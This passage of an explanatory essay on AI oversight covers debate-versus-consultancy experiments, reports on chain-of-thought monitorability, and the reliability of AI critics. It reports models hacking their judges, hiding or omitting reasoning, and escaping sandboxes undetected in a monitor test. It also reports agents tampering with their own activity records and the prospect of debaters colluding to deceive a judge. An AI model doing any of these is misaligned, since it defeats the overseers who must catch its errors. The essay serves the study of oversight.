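Voting also leaves the judges' weaknesses in place for a stronger model to exploit. To measure how much this matters, researchers rebuilt Irving and colleagues' game, in which a judge recognised digits from a few pixels. In the new version, the judge sees four of an image's 36 squares and says which of ten classes the image belongs to. One player names a class and tries to get the judge to accept it, whether or not it is correct. In consultancy, this player chooses all four squares, while in debate an opponent chooses two of them.

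The researchers controlled the players' strength with a quantiliser, which ranks the available moves by how well they would work on the judge and picks one at random from the top part of the list. A player choosing from the whole list moves at random, while one limited to the best move fully exploits the judge's weaknesses.

In all six image datasets, consultants named the right class less often as they grew stronger, with declines of 3.1% to 22.8%. Accuracy in debate stayed about the same at every strength. At full strength, debate was 4.8% to 22.9% more accurate than consultancy.

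Debate mostly prevented a loss, since the opponent stopped the first player from fooling the judge but gave the judge little extra information. It was never more than 2.9% better than consultancy with randomly chosen squares, which was hard to beat because it in effect averages the judge's opinion over many views of the image.

The judge in those tests had learned from random squares, not from squares that a player had chosen to influence it. When the researchers trained judges on squares that players chose, debate lost its advantage. On ordinary digits, the judge was right 95.8% of the time after consultancy and 92.3% after the best form of debate. A lab with enough questions with known answers could keep retraining an AI judge this way, but it can't retrain people nearly as much or as often.

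There is good evidence that optimising against a fixed judge eventually makes its approval less reliable, since language models have also learned to hack their judges in training. The evidence that an opponent prevents this is weaker, because the image players could search every continuation of a tiny game, and Kenton and colleagues' critic delayed the problem only when it learned alongside the model it criticised.

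### Less material to check

Critics and judges both need something to examine, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer can read this chain of thought for mistakes or signs of bad intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this opportunity promising but possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

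The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well observers can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

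One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

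In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. The test used a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

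These tests show that models can hide their reasoning, but they don't measure how often models do so in ordinary use. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out without being told to. It also reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, their written reasoning remained transparent. So visible reasoning is still useful, but an overseer can rely on it less than before.

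OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect the trend to continue. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes from them that models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

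This loss would probably hurt novices more than experts. A mathematician given an answer without the working can try to solve the problem independently, but a layman who had been checking each step has nothing left to check.

Longer tasks create the opposite problem by giving the overseer too much to review. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* predicts that trust in AI will depend on the quality of oversight as systems take on longer and more autonomous work. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, and its overseer has time to examine 50. A random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including the harmful action. With 10,000 actions, the chance falls to 0.5%. Expertise would improve these odds only if it helped the overseer guess which actions to examine.

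### Can better critics keep up?

Better AI also means better critics, which could tell the overseer where to look. A stronger model may find a bug that an older critic missed, pick the one relevant page out of thousands, or write out the missing steps of a solution. In three of Engels and colleagues' four games, general ability helped the overseeing side more than the side trying to escape oversight. Elasky and colleagues found that a weaker judge with a strong model's critique could outperform the strong model judging without a critique. In chess, however, human operators had almost nothing left to correct as engines improved.

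This help keeps pace only if the critic becomes more reliable as the supervised model does. As with the radiologists, the overseer must correct more wrong answers than he or she rejects right ones. Suppose the overseer, with the critic's help, rejects 48% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. Compared with accepting everything, this raises accuracy by 7.2 points when the AI is wrong 20% of the time. When the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, it lowers accuracy by about two points and produces about three false alarms for every error caught. To break even while catching the same share of errors, the overseer would have to reject fewer than 1% of right answers.

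The critic must also be able and willing to report what is wrong. An older model that people have good reason to trust may be unable to find the newest model's errors, while a critic as capable as the newest model may be no more trustworthy. Developers could reward the critic and the model for exposing each other's mistakes, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Even an honest critic won't report errors it would also make, so a critic from the same model family may miss the errors that matter most.

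Finally, the critic has to provide evidence that the overseer can assess in the time available. A verified quotation may be enough when the answer lies in a document. When a model solves a problem without showing its working, a critic can write a new derivation, but a novice may find it no easier to check than the original answer.

Developers could check whether critics' help is keeping pace with new models by testing overseers and the latest critic on answers from each model that are already known to be right or wrong. Poor results could show that critics are falling behind, but good results would be less conclusive because the test would include only mistakes that someone had already found.
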